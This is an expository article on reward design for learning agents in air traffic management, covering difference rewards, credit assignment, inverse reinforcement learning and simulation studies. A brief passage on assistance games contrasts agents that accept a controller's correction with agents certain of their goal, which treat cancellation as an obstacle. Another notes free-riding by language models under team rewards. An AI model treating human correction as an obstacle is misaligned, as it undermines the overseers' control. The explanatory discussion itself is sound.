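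Carvell and colleagues chose their weights by trying a range of configurations and measuring success on the same three criteria that earn the bonuses. For navigation, distance from the route has a weight of 1 and frequent commands a weight of 0.25. When the agent also has to keep the two aircraft apart, safety has a weight of 2 and frequent commands 0.3. In the navigation case, an isolated command loses the agent a little over one point in total, and an aircraft 6 miles off its route loses it about 0.6 points every six seconds, so a command is worth issuing if it saves roughly twelve seconds at that distance. The success criteria do not test whether a controller would find this trade reasonable. The trained agent used about 7 commands per aircraft even before the program combined them, far below the limit of 30, so a much weaker penalty might have met the criteria too.

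The second paper, *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026), concerns small aircraft that can hover, such as air taxis. Each aircraft has an agent that can advise it to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind large language models, used here to process the positions and speeds of nearby aircraft.) While the agent predicts no traffic conflict, it receives a reward for keeping the aircraft close to its desired speed. Once it predicts one, that reward stops and it receives a penalty that grows as the predicted loss of separation gets closer in time. If separation is lost, it receives a further penalty that grows as the aircraft get closer together. The penalty for coming within 500 feet is 100 points.

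This is a more careful design than a plain sum, because an agent cannot collect points for speed while a conflict is looming. It still did not fix the balance between speed and safety. Aziz and Wei trained networks of three depths on the same reward and tested each over 1,000 runs:

| Depth of network | Time within 10 knots of desired speed | Near collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 69.8% | 0.002 |
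| 2 layers | 65.2% | 0.001 |
| 3 layers | 72.0% | 0.037 |

The deepest network kept closest to the desired speeds but had about eighteen times as many near collisions as the shallowest. Aziz and Wei suggest that deeper networks may over-optimise the speed reward, which they receive at every step, at the expense of avoiding rarer, more serious penalties. They also suggest that the deeper networks needed more training. The same reward weights led to different behaviour, so a designer has to check the agents' behaviour as well as the reward formula.

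The discount rate is an easily overlooked weight in this system, and choosing it is as much a judgement about safety as choosing the 100-point penalty. Like most reinforcement learning, the method discounts future rewards, in this case by 1% per one-second step, so a 100-point penalty five minutes away counts as about 5 points now. The earlier penalties for predicted conflicts make up for some of this.

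### A central authority or a market

A researcher can reasonably choose the weights in a simulator, but in real airspace α determines how much delay airlines and passengers bear to spare controllers an overload. All three groups have a claim to be consulted about its value.

The simplest arrangement is to let one authority choose. *Central Authority–Controlled Air Traffic Flow Management* compares a model in which a central authority makes all the decisions with current practice, in which it shares them with the airlines, and finds that central control makes the network more efficient. The authority can also consider effects on people who have no say in the decision, such as the controller in the next sector. But it needs to know how much harm a delay would do to each flight, and often it doesn't. The airline knows which of its aircraft has forty passengers about to miss a connection, and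 which is half empty with a long stop ahead and so would be better to hold.

Markets use that knowledge. Vazirani (2011), in *A Market for Air Traffic Flow Management*, proposed letting airlines pay, at the going rate, to remove delay from the flights they care about most. An airline would have to supply only one number per flight. Vazirani considers the fairness problem solved because "whoever pays gets smaller delays", but this is only one answer to the problem, and a poor airline may object to it.

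Airlines could also bargain. Raffard (2005) proposed the *Nash bargaining solution*, which picks the plan that maximises the product of the parties' gains compared with having no agreement. If one plan saves two airlines 30 and 10 minutes, and another saves them 18 minutes each, the products are 300 and 324, so the second plan is chosen even though it saves four fewer minutes in total. Raffard's method spreads the calculation among the airlines so each can keep its costs private.

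A newer scheme, described in *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026), replaces money with credits that airlines can spend only on slots. It starts from the slots each airline already has. If bad weather cuts an airport from 52 arrivals an hour to 39, an airline with 8 slots in that hour is entitled to 6. It can land 7 flights and spend credits on the extra one, or land 5 and receive credits to spend later in the day.

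They simulated this at San Francisco on a day with 591 scheduled arrivals. In a mild disruption, the modelled costs of delay fell from $72,200 under an ordinary ground delay program to between $25,900 and $42,500. In a severe one, with the airport closed for two hours and at half capacity for five more, the result depended heavily on how the organisers shared out the starting credits:

| Starting credits | Total cost (millions) | Cancelled flights | Passengers on cancelled flights |
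|---|---|---|---|
| No market (ground delay) | $6.08 | 30 | 4,000 |
| Equal for every airline | $5.00 | 51 | 6,600 |
| By cost of delaying its flights | $5.40 | 34 | 3,300 |
| By number of seats | $5.35 | 31 | 2,700 |
| By number of flights | $5.65 | 33 | 4,100 |

Equal credits give the lowest total cost but strand the most passengers. The model counts only a $305 refund for each stranded passenger, and Kim and colleagues accept that real cancellations cost airlines more. Somebody still has to choose a row, which is much like choosing α.

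Kim and colleagues also prove that such a market cannot, in general, do all four of these things at once: leave no mutually beneficial trade undone, make honest bidding every airline's best strategy, guarantee that nobody loses by taking part, and protect the credit share of airlines that sit out a round. They kept the last two and approximated the first two.

The bigger weakness of using markets to choose G is that they leave out controllers, who handle the traffic that results from airlines' slot trades but hold no credits themselves. Newcomers also struggle to enter airports that ration slots, because "grandfather rights" let airlines keep the slots they use, according to *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026). Slots do occasionally come up for auction, and JetBlue won 22 at LaGuardia for $58.5 million after Spirit Airlines' bankruptcy in 2026. Such auctions suit long-term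 rights. For deciding who waits each day, a market seems best at dividing a given amount of delay among airlines, after a public authority has decided how much traffic each sector should take.

### Rewards that count other parties' costs

Parties who bargain for themselves can agree on something that is bad for the system. *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (Im, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for managers of neighbouring airspace sectors, who have to agree on how to reroute traffic. Each manager proposes a plan, and they then trade credits until they all accept one. Trading alone guarantees only a plan that everyone can accept, and all the proposals may be poor.

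Their remedy changes what each manager optimises. If a deal would require some managers to spend more credits than they have, a central authority cancels it and starts a new round, in which everyone's proposals must give some weight to those managers' costs. Suppose sector X can choose between a plan that costs it 10 and its neighbour 40, and a plan that costs it 20 and its neighbour 15. X proposes the first if it considers only its own costs. Once it must give its neighbour's costs more than 0.4 times the weight of its own, it proposes the second, and the total cost falls from 50 to 35. The weight on others' costs grows with each round, so the proposals become more alike. The authority can allow more rounds by raising a tax parameter. More rounds can bring the result closer to the lowest total cost, but they take longer and leave the managers less freedom.

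This approach is very attractive for programs, because their designers can write concern for others directly into the reward, but it is weaker for people and companies. The scheme assumes that everyone is self-interested but follows the rules, and an airline or a facility told to minimise a blend of its own and its rivals' costs might quietly go on minimising only its own. The authority also needs to know the operating costs it is weighting. Im and colleagues define the best outcome for the system as the lowest sum of the negotiating parties' costs, so effects on passengers and pilots count only if some manager's costs include them.

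### Learning the goal from controllers' behaviour

A designer can try to infer the weights from what skilled people do instead of asking people for them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes a record of expert decisions and searches for a reward that would make those decisions good ones. The designer can then train an agent on that reward.

Learning the objective from experts makes most sense where they know a good result when they see one but can't write down what makes it good. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) gives the example of particle accelerators, where operators judge whether a beam is "good" by intuition built up over decades. Controllers' judgement is probably similar. In air traffic, *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control* (2019) used real flight data to learn a cost function representing the rules of traffic around an airport, so nobody had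 to guess how much each factor mattered. Routes planned with it imitated the real arrival routes and separation rules, and the paper describes them as safe, feasible and efficient.

The main difficulty is that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. In the three-fix example, suppose an observer sees that controllers always hold traffic at two fixes. Every α from 2.5 to 20 fits this equally well. Then a storm cuts the sector's capacity from 10 to 9. If α = 3, two fixes should still hold, because the penalty is 52, compared with 60 for three. If α = 19, all three should hold, because the penalty is 60, compared with 116 for two. The agent cannot learn from the old record how many fixes should hold in a storm, when the choice matters most.

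A common remedy, which the 2019 study used, is *maximum entropy* inverse reinforcement learning. It picks the reward whose resulting behaviour matches the experts' on average and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a unique answer without adding arbitrary assumptions, but that answer may not be what the controllers care about.

The designer also has to choose which factors the reward may contain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) warns that mistakes in this choice can lead to misreading the expert's intentions, and to danger in applications such as self-driving cars. Perhaps the controllers hold aircraft at only two fixes because holding at the third takes a lot of radio calls. If the reward can include only delay and congestion, the method will infer that controllers care little about one aircraft too many.

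Even perfect inference from the human record would recover the controllers' goals and any bad habits, but not the goals of airlines or passengers. A new kind of agent may have no human record to learn from. Controllers also differ, which raises the separate question of whether to match advice to an individual controller's style.

### Agents that are uncertain about the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning normally ends with one reward, which the agent then pursues as if it were certainly right. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes an *assistance game*, in which the agent stays uncertain about the reward. The human and the agent share a goal, but only the human knows what it is. The agent assigns a probability to each possible goal, updates the probabilities as it watches the human act, and picks the action with the best expected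 result, which may be to ask a question or wait.

Suppose the agent in the storm example, with the capacity at 9, gives α = 3 and α = 19 equal chances. If it has to act at once, it should hold all three fixes, which counts as 60 minutes of delay whichever weight is right. Holding two would count as 52 or 116 minutes, an average of 84. If it asks first, it can hold two fixes when α is 3 and three when α is 19, for an average of 56. Asking therefore saves an average of 4 minutes, before counting the interruption to the controller. The agent should ask if that interruption counts as less than 4 minutes of delay, and otherwise hold all three fixes.

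An agent built this way has a reason to accept correction, because a controller's decision to cancel its order is evidence about the goal. An agent certain of its G would treat the cancellation as an obstacle to a good score. Having a reason to accept correction is a considerable advantage in a system whose designers admit that they have left things out.

However, this works only if the right goal is among the possibilities the agent considers. If the agent considers only different values of α, it will treat every cancellation as information about congestion, even when the controller's real reason was the radio workload, and it may become confident in a wrong answer. The basic game also includes only one human. If asked about the storm, the controller of the crowded sector might well answer as if α were 19, while an airline with four flights waiting might answer as if α were 3. Asking more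 questions would not settle the matter, because both answers would be honest and the two disagree about the goal itself. The FAA would still have to decide how much each answer counts.

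## How can each agent's reward be made to agree with the system objective?

After choosing G, designers must decide which score each agent learns from. They could give an agent a *local reward*, which counts only what happens in its own area, or a *team reward*, which is G itself, the same for every agent. As Tumer warned, an agent pursuing a local reward can harm the rest of the system, and a team reward can hide an agent's own effect on G. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, both at NASA Ames in the late 1990s, developed a theory of *collectives* to find rewards that avoid both problems. A collective is a group of agents that each maximise their own reward, together with a G that rates the whole group's behaviour.

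In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) list air traffic control as a possible application, but note that the agents there would be people, whose preferences are relatively inflexible. Learning agents added to the system are programs, so designers can write their rewards directly.

The three-fix example is small enough to test each reward by hand. Each agent either sends all 5 of its aircraft or holds 2 of them for 10 minutes. With α = 5, the total cost was 125 when no agent held aircraft, 65 when one did, 45 when two did and 60 when all three did.

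### Factoredness

Suppose each agent's reward counts only the delay at its own fix. An agent then scores −20 for holding and 0 for sending, whatever the others do. All three correctly learn to send, but because the reward is wrong, the cost is 125, nearly three times the minimum.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, define the property that this reward lacks. Let z stand for the actions of all the agents together, and gᵢ for the reward of agent i. The rewards are *factored* if, for every agent i and every pair z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does,

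gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) if and only if G(z) ≥ G(z′)

When one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, that agent's reward rises if the system objective G rises, falls if G falls, and stays the same if G does.

Rewards can also be partly factored. *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) suggests several measures of how factored a reward is, including the probability that a random change of action moves the reward and G in the same direction. In the example, the other two fixes have four possible combinations of actions. Sending is better for G only when both of them hold, and holding is better in the other three cases. The local reward is always higher for sending, so it agrees with G in one case out of four.

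Dividing G among the agents so that their rewards add up to it exactly may not solve this problem. Suppose each agent loses points for its own delay and a third of the congestion penalty. When all three send, each loses about 42 points. An agent that switches to holding loses only 35, which is 20 for its delay and 15 for its share of the remaining congestion. A second agent then loses 15 if it keeps sending and about 22 if it holds, so it keeps sending. The agents settle on one holder and a total loss of 65, although a second holder would reduce the total to 45. The second agent has no incentive to hold because it would bear all of its own delay but receive only a third of the benefit from reduced congestion.

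Wolpert and colleagues got a much worse result from dividing G in a version of the El Farol bar problem, a puzzle about overcrowding. Every week, 168 agents each picked one of seven nights to visit a bar. The total enjoyment on a night was highest with 6 visitors and fell steeply in a large crowd. The agents who came each night shared that night's enjoyment equally, so all the agents' rewards added up to G. The agents spread evenly over the week, about 24 a night, so every night was overcrowded. The total enjoyment in a typical run was 3.25, a quarter of what the same agents achieved with a better reward.

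### Learnability

A team reward is factored by definition because gᵢ equals G, but it is noisy. Suppose G also counts a distant sector that none of the three fixes can affect, where congestion lowers G by 0 on a calm day and 500 on a stormy one, with equal probability. An agent that faces one holder and one sender receives −45 or −545 for holding, and −65 or −565 for sending. If it holds on a stormy day and sends on a calm one, holding looks 480 points worse than sending, although it is 20 points better in the same weather.

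*Learnability* measures this problem. Wolpert and colleagues define it as the sensitivity of an agent's reward to its own action, divided by the sensitivity of that reward to everyone else's actions:

learnability = ‖∂gᵢ/∂zᵢ‖ / ‖∂gᵢ/∂z₋ᵢ‖

Here z₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all agents except i. For a choice between separate options, such as holding and sending, Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* uses a statistical version of learnability. It divides the difference between the average rewards for two actions by the typical random variation in the reward (the square root of its average variance). In the example with the distant sector, the difference is 20 and the random variation is 250, so the learnability is 0.08. The agent would have to try each action about 1,250 times before the difference in averages was likely to be twice its standard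 error.

With thousands of agents, each agent's actions add noise to every other agent's reward. Tumer and Wolpert's *A Survey of Collectives* compares this problem to paying staff in stock options. The options align employees' interests with the company's, but they usually work better in small companies, because an employee of a large one can hardly see how their work affects the share price.

The local reward is at the other extreme. Its learnability is unlimited because no one else's action changes the delay at an agent's own fix. After trying each action once, the agent can tell which one gives it the highest reward, but that action is the wrong one for the system.

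### The difference reward

The way out is to remove from G whatever an agent cannot affect, without changing which of its actions looks best. A designer can safely subtract any quantity that depends only on the other agents' actions, because that lowers the reward for all of agent i's options by the same amount. One such quantity is the value G would have had if agent i had taken some fixed default action cᵢ. Subtracting it gives the *difference reward*:

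Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z − zᵢ + cᵢ)

The expression z − zᵢ + cᵢ means the actions of all the agents, with agent i's action replaced by the default.

The proof that this reward is factored is short. Take any z and z′ that differ only in agent i's action. Taking that action out of both and putting in cᵢ leaves the same set of actions, so the subtracted term is the same for z and z′. It cancels when one difference reward is subtracted from the other:

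Dᵢ(z) − Dᵢ(z′) = G(z) − G(z′)

When agent i changes its action, its reward therefore changes by the same amount as G. This holds for any form of G, including any α and any terms a designer adds for fairness or workload. According to Wolpert, a reward is factored exactly when it is a strictly increasing function of G with the other agents' actions fixed. A designer can therefore multiply D by a positive number, for instance to keep the rewards in a convenient range.

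In the three-fix example, a natural default is to remove the agent's aircraft altogether. If one of the other two fixes holds and the other sends, they put 8 aircraft into the sector, which has room for 10, and cause 20 minutes of delay, so G without this agent is −20. If the agent holds, G is −45 and its reward is −45 − (−20) = −25. If it sends, G is −65 and its reward is −65 − (−20) = −45.

| What the other two fixes do | G if this agent holds | G if it sends | G without its aircraft | D for holding | D for sending |
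|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both send | −65 | −125 | 0 | **−65** | −125 |
| One holds, one sends | −45 | −65 | −20 | **−25** | −45 |
| Both hold | −60 | −45 | −40 | −20 | **−5** |

In every row, the action with the higher D is also the one with the higher G.

The distant storm no longer changes the agent's reward, because on a stormy day it adds −500 to both G(z) and the subtracted term. An agent next to one holder and one sender therefore gets −25 for holding and −45 for sending in any weather. The agent also needs less information, because it can ignore every sector that its actions don't affect. In the bar problem, an agent with a difference reward needs to know only how many others came on its own night, while one with the team reward needs the attendance on all seven nights. After 2,000 weeks, the typical total enjoyment was 13.05 with difference rewards and 6.01 with the team reward.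 The team reward eventually reached the best result, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward.

The proof keeps everyone else's actions fixed, which is harder to justify when the others can react. Suppose an agent orders a hold at 2 pm, and the agent at the next fix responds by changing its own order at 3 pm. If the designer replaces only the 2 pm order with the default, the subtracted term still contains the neighbour's reaction, so it depends on what the first agent did and the proof fails. Wolpert and colleagues solve this by replacing everything the agent's action influenced, which they call its *effect set*, with fixed values. The resulting sequence of events need not be one that could really happen, so the designer doesn't have to work out how the day would have gone without the agent. But the designer must know which later events the agent influenced,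 and this may be hard to tell if controllers respond to its orders in their own ways.

### What to subtract

Since every default gives a factored reward, designers can pick the default whose reward is easiest to learn from. Wolpert and Tumer call a difference reward with a fixed default the *Wonderful Life utility*, after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees how his town would have turned out if he had never lived. The default can be the agent's absence, as in the film, or one of its ordinary actions.

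Their *Aristocrat utility* subtracts an average over all the agent's actions:

AUᵢ(z) = G(z) − Σₐ f(a) G(z − zᵢ + a)

Here f(a) is the proportion of time the agent takes action a. The reward is positive if the action led to a higher G than the agent's choices would on average, given what everyone else did. If an agent holds half the time, and one other agent holds while another sends, the average G is −55, so the agent's reward is +10 for holding and −10 for sending. The average does not depend on which action the agent took this time, so the same proof applies. Tumer and Wolpert show that, under mild assumptions, no other choice of what to subtract gives higher learnability.

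The disadvantage is that the designer has to calculate G for every action the agent might have taken. *A Survey of Collectives* recommends an approximation that needs less computation: use the agent's average action as the default, even if the agent could not take that action. In the three-fix example, an agent that holds two aircraft half the time and none otherwise would have a default of holding one. According to the survey, this almost always produces a much better G than removing the agent does.

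The three-fix example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the other two fixes each hold half the time, as they might early in training, and the agent tries holding and sending equally often.

| Reward | How often it agrees with G | Learnability, shared sector only | Learnability with the distant storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own delay only | 1 case in 4 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Team reward | Always | 0.96 | 0.08 |
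| Difference reward, aircraft removed | Always | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Difference reward, default is to send | Always | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Aristocrat utility | Always | 1.60 | 1.60 |

With the storm included, an agent must try each action about 1,100 times under the team reward, about 20 times if the designer removes its aircraft, and about 3 times under the Aristocrat utility.

Without the storm, however, removing the aircraft makes learning harder than it is with the team reward. If the agent sends, G ranges from −125 when both of the others send to −45 when both hold. The subtraction leaves −125 unchanged but raises −45 to −5, so the reward varies more than before. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* gives the usual argument that subtracting preserves the influence of the agent's own action while greatly reducing the influence of everyone else's. This is reasonable to expect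 in a large system, where removing one agent barely changes how G depends on the rest, but not when three fixes share one crowded sector and each controls a third of the traffic. Difference rewards are best at removing noise from parts of the system that an agent hardly affects, and they do not reliably remove noise from its close neighbours.

Experiments also show that factored rewards can perform very differently. In Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari's *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, 100 simulated people each chose three of four music formats, and their satisfaction depended partly on their friends' choices and on prices. One difference reward had a default of choosing no format, which amounts to removing the person from the market. Another had a default of choosing all four. Both were factored, but the second outperformed the first by a factor of more than 100.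 In another experiment, Tumer and Wolpert had agents select a group of faulty measuring devices whose errors would cancel out. A larger pool of devices should allow a better selection, but only the agents with the Aristocrat utility used the extra choice effectively. With 1,000 devices, they did up to twenty times better than a simple search.

In general, no reward can be both perfectly factored and perfectly learnable. A perfectly learnable reward depends only on the agent's own actions, so in the three-fix example it would have to be higher for the same action every day, whether holding or sending. But holding is better for G when at most one other fix holds, and sending is better when both others hold. A reward that agrees with G therefore has to depend on the other agents' actions, which add noise to it. Both properties are possible only if each agent's best action never depends on what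 the others do, and then the agents have nothing to coordinate.

### When factored rewards still lead to a bad result

Factoredness concerns one agent changing its action while the others keep theirs. Some improvements require two agents to change together. Suppose the agents on either side of a boundary can both space traffic by distance (A) or both space it by time (B), and G depends on their choices like this:

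| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 5 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 0 | 10 |

If both agents use A and one switches to B, G falls from 5 to 0. The switching agent's difference reward also falls by 5, so neither has a reason to switch alone, although both would do better if they both used B. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own action. Wolpert shows that with factored rewards, the equilibria are exactly the outcomes in which no single agent can improve G, and notes that changing several actions at once might still improve it. No choice of default removes this equilibrium, because every factored reward has the same equilibria as G.

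Whether learning agents fall into the trap depends on how they start. B is the better choice only if the other agent chooses it more than a third of the time. Two agents that begin by choosing at random average 5 points with B and 2.5 with A, so both soon settle on B. But if they start from an established practice of using A and try B at random 5% of the time, each averages 4.75 points with A and 0.5 with B, and both try B in the same round only once in 400 rounds on average. This is worrying for added agents, because they join a system full of established practices. In this simple case an outside authority such as the FAA's Command Center could order both sides to switch, but only after somebody noticed that B would be better.

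Designers can also make joint changes part of the learning process. In Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari's method, the agents propose a new set of actions together, and a central step then accepts or rejects the whole set according to G, occasionally accepting a worse one so that the search doesn't get stuck. In a test on packing 20 items into as few bins as possible, the central step helped a little, but the choice of reward made far more difference. With difference rewards, 72% of the runs came within one bin of the best result, compared with 64% when the agents learned without the central step. With a team reward, no runs came that close, with or without the central step.

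In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combine difference rewards with *potential-based shaping*, which gives agents a bonus for moving towards situations that the designer considers promising. Shaping doesn't change the Nash equilibria, so the trap at A would still exist, but a bonus for using B could make the agents less likely to end up in it. The designer has to know enough about the problem to choose which situations should earn the bonus.

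Agents that change their actions at the same moment can also miss the best outcome even when there is no worse equilibrium for them to get stuck in. In the three-fix example, the only equilibria have two fixes holding, which is the best outcome. But if all three agents are sending, each would do better to hold. If they all switch at once, three fixes hold and the cost is 60. Each agent then does better by sending, so they all switch back and the cost returns to 125. Each switch would have improved G if the other two agents had not switched as well. Designers can reduce this risk by making the agents change gradually or at different times. In the experiment with faulty devices, Tumer and Wolpert switched on learning for only a few agents at a time, to make the change less abrupt for the others.

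A factored reward also doesn't protect anything that G leaves out, such as a controller's radio workload, or the other agents' rewards. As Wolpert notes, a change that raises one agent's reward may lower another's. In the bar problem, the best arrangement put 6 agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, overcrowding one night to keep the rest uncrowded. This is harmless in a simulation, but if the 132 were flights, their passengers and the controllers who had to handle them would object.

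### Learning the counterfactual

To calculate a difference reward, a designer needs to know what G would have been if the agent had acted differently (the *counterfactual*). This takes one line of arithmetic in the three-fix example, but in more realistic settings G may come from a slow simulator or from events that happen only once. In *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning*, Proper and Tumer therefore trained a program to predict G, so they could compute difference rewards quickly from its predictions.

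Later methods often use a *critic*, a neural network that learns during training to predict the total reward that will follow from a given situation and set of actions. A well-known example is COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. For each agent, COMA takes the critic's prediction for the actions that the agents really took. It then subtracts the average prediction over everything this agent could have done, weighted by how likely it was to do each thing:

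Aᵢ = Q(s, z) − Σₐ πᵢ(a) Q(s, z − zᵢ + a)

Q is the critic's prediction, s is the situation, and πᵢ(a) is the agent's current probability of choosing action a. This is the Aristocrat utility with Q in place of G.

The proof of factoredness still works, but only for the critic's estimate of G. Suppose an agent holds half the time and faces one agent that holds and one that sends. The critic correctly predicts −45 for holding but predicts −40 for sending, when the true figure is −65. The average prediction is −42.5, so holding scores −2.5, sending scores +2.5, and the agent learns to send. An error that was the same for both actions would cancel out, like the distant storm. The designer therefore has to check whether the critic ranks an agent's options correctly, because a critic can predict the total well and still rank them wrongly.

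### Teams of language models

Designers face the same problem when they train teams of language models. If one model writes a plan and another carries it out, for example, the designer has to decide how much each contributed to the result. Each action is now a whole message, so a program can't average over every alternative. Some methods don't try to separate the models' contributions. MAGRPO (2025) gives every message in a run the same score, which is a team reward again. This allows *free-riding*, in which one model contributes little and is rewarded for its partner's work. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses counterfactuals to counter free-riding, but argues that the straightforward way of computing them takes too much computation for long texts. It looks for comparisons that need little extra text generation.

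Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that a team of language models, unlike aircraft, can often go back and try again. If everything the models read is in a written record, a program can restart the team from any point in it. Their method, C3, returns to one message and has the same model write several alternatives. The later models then finish the task from each alternative, usually several times. The score for a message is its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives. Unlike a difference reward that keeps everyone else's actions fixed, this score includes the later models' reactions.

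One test of a critic's predictions used the method on a team of two models, running each alternative message 16 times to get a reference ranking. The critic's rankings had a correlation of only 0.29 with the reference, and two or four times as much training data did not close the gap. C3 reached 0.69 with 4 runs of each alternative, close to the 0.73 correlation between two separate 16-run references. This is strong evidence against trusting that critic, though it comes from one small team solving maths problems.

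Better credit assignment improved training on the harder problems. Chen and colleagues trained a two-model team built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three ways. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, the team scored 82.8% when trained with C3, 74.5% with MAGRPO's shared score and 69.3% with a method that uses a critic. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, C3 and MAGRPO tied at 93.4%.

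The method works less well when the first message has little effect on the result. Chen and colleagues split their repeated runs into two halves and compared how each half ranked the alternatives for the first message. The correlation between the rankings was 0.64 in a chain of two models and 0.01 in a chain of ten. In the longer chain, the random variation was roughly double, and the real differences between the alternatives were smaller by a factor of about 25. An agent at one fix among thousands could face the same difficulty, because subtraction removes noise but does not enlarge a small effect.

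They also criticise methods that judge a model by deleting its message, because the later models then receive input they would never normally get. This changes the score of every alternative at that point by the same amount, so the order of the alternatives stays the same and the reward is still factored, in Wolpert and Tumer's terms. The error matters when a designer compares scores between models, such as when deciding which one to replace.

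Random events can also distort a rerun. In the three-fix example, a program could estimate the difference reward by running the day again without the agent's aircraft. If the program generates new weather for the second run, the distant storm may appear in only one of the runs. The storm then adds random variation of about 354 to the reward, more than the 250 in the team reward. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) prevents this in the training of language-model agents by using the same random numbers for the real choice and the alternative. Researchers have compared simulations this way since at least the early 1990s, but the paper describes itself as the first to use the method for assigning credit in language-model training.

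The computation required is still an obstacle. The review *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (May 2026) found only one method among those it covered, C3, that estimated counterfactual credit for individual messages, and noted that the computation grows with the number of messages and the length of the record. *COSAC* (2026) requires less computation because, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the method splits the team's score into a sum of one part per agent and needs no new reward calculations. A simple sum would not suit the three fixes, where the value of holding depends on how many others hold.

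C3's guarantee holds only if the record includes everything that affects the outcome. In air traffic, the record would omit a great deal, including the weather and the controllers' thinking. Real traffic also can't be replayed with one action changed, so agents added to real airspace would have to get their counterfactuals from a simulator or a critic. Their rewards would agree with G only as far as that model ranked their options correctly.

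## Do agents with such rewards stop hindering each other in simulated traffic?

Kagan Tumer, Adrian Agogino and their colleagues tested difference rewards on simulated American air traffic in a series of papers from 2007 to 2014. In nearly every test, agents with these rewards produced less delay and congestion than agents with a team reward. The gains varied widely, and the largest published gains come from tests in which the alternatives did unusually badly.

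### The simulator and the agents

Most of the experiments used FACET (Future ATM Concepts Evaluation Tool), a NASA simulator that projects flights forward from their flight plans and counts the aircraft in each sector. The FAA and more than 40 other organisations used it. In each round the agents sent FACET their orders, FACET simulated the traffic, and the agents computed their rewards from the resulting counts.

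Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, put 20 agents at fixes and let each set the miles in trail. They wrote flight plans for 300 aircraft, 200 of which passed through one overloaded sector within four hours. In a harder version, the other 100 passed through a second, milder point of congestion elsewhere in the country, so agents near it had to learn different settings. All results are averages of 30 runs.

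The agents learned with the simple table of estimates described at the start. They faced the same flights in every round and did not observe the weather or the traffic. They learned a plan for one set of flights, so they would have to learn again for each day's forecast.

The published scores are the best that each method had found so far, not the average of its rounds. This is fair for planning, since a traffic manager would use only the best plan. But the scores are a poor guide to how agents would perform while learning on real traffic. Each agent picked its order at random a quarter of the time, so on average five of the 20 were experimenting in any round, and in real airspace those experiments would affect flights.

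The system objective again combined delay B and congestion C, but with a different weighting from the 2012 formula given earlier:

G = −((1 − α)B + αC)

Here α runs from 0, where only delay counts, to 1, where only congestion counts. It was usually 0.5. The congestion term, C, grew exponentially with the number of aircraft above a sector's capacity. The delay term, B, counted the aircraft still in the congested sector after a cut-off, 200 minutes for one sector and 175 for the other, and weighted each by how late it was. A flight due after one hour could therefore arrive after three without adding to B. The 2008 experiments on spacing and ground delay fixed this by comparing the traffic with what would have happened without any orders.

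### Estimating D from a black box

*Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) notes that the hard part of computing D is the counterfactual, the value of G without the agent's own order. FACET simulates all the traffic together, so each agent's counterfactual takes another simulation. With 20 agents, each round needs 21 simulations. If a simulation takes two seconds, 2,100 rounds take 70 minutes with a team reward and more than 24 hours with exact D.

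Tumer and Agogino avoided the extra simulations with an estimate:

1. They split G into a slow part and a fast part. FACET takes seconds to produce the aircraft counts, f(z). A known formula, G_f, then turns the counts into penalties in microseconds.
2. They assumed that each agent makes its own separate contribution to the counts, so that f(z) is the sum of all the contributions fᵢ(zᵢ). Nobody can observe a single contribution.
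3. For each order an agent can give, they kept a running average of the counts in the rounds when it gave that order. If the agents choose independently, everyone else's contribution is the same on average whichever order this agent gives. The difference between two of its averages is therefore the effect of its own order.
4. They shifted the latest counts by that difference and applied the penalty formula to the result.

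In symbols, with E for an average over past rounds:

D ≈ G_f(f(z)) − G_f(f(z) − E[f | zᵢ] + E[f | cᵢ])

For example, a sector with a capacity of 10 might have held an average of 13 aircraft when an agent ordered 25 miles in trail and 16 when it ordered none. If the agent ordered 25 miles in the latest round and the sector held 12, the sector would probably have held 12 − 13 + 16 = 15 without the order. The squared congestion penalty, with the weight of 5 from the three-fix example, is then 20 instead of 125. The order earns the agent 105 points, minus the penalty for any delay it caused.

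A second version replaces E[f | cᵢ] with the average over all rounds. This average uses more data, and the reward now compares the agent's order with its typical behaviour. If the agent had given each order half the time, the overall average would be 14.5, the estimated count would be 13.5 and the reward would be about 41.

Both versions require that the agents' contributions add together and that the agents choose without seeing one another's orders. The estimates can also be skewed because the neighbours are learning at the same time. If an agent mostly tried 0 miles in the early rounds, when its neighbours were still ordering badly, and 25 miles later on, its average for the 25-mile order will include some of the neighbours' improvement. Occasional random orders limit this error, because the agent keeps collecting new data on every option. In the 2007 tests, agents with estimated D did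 no better than agents with the team reward early in learning, when the averages were inaccurate, but did better later.

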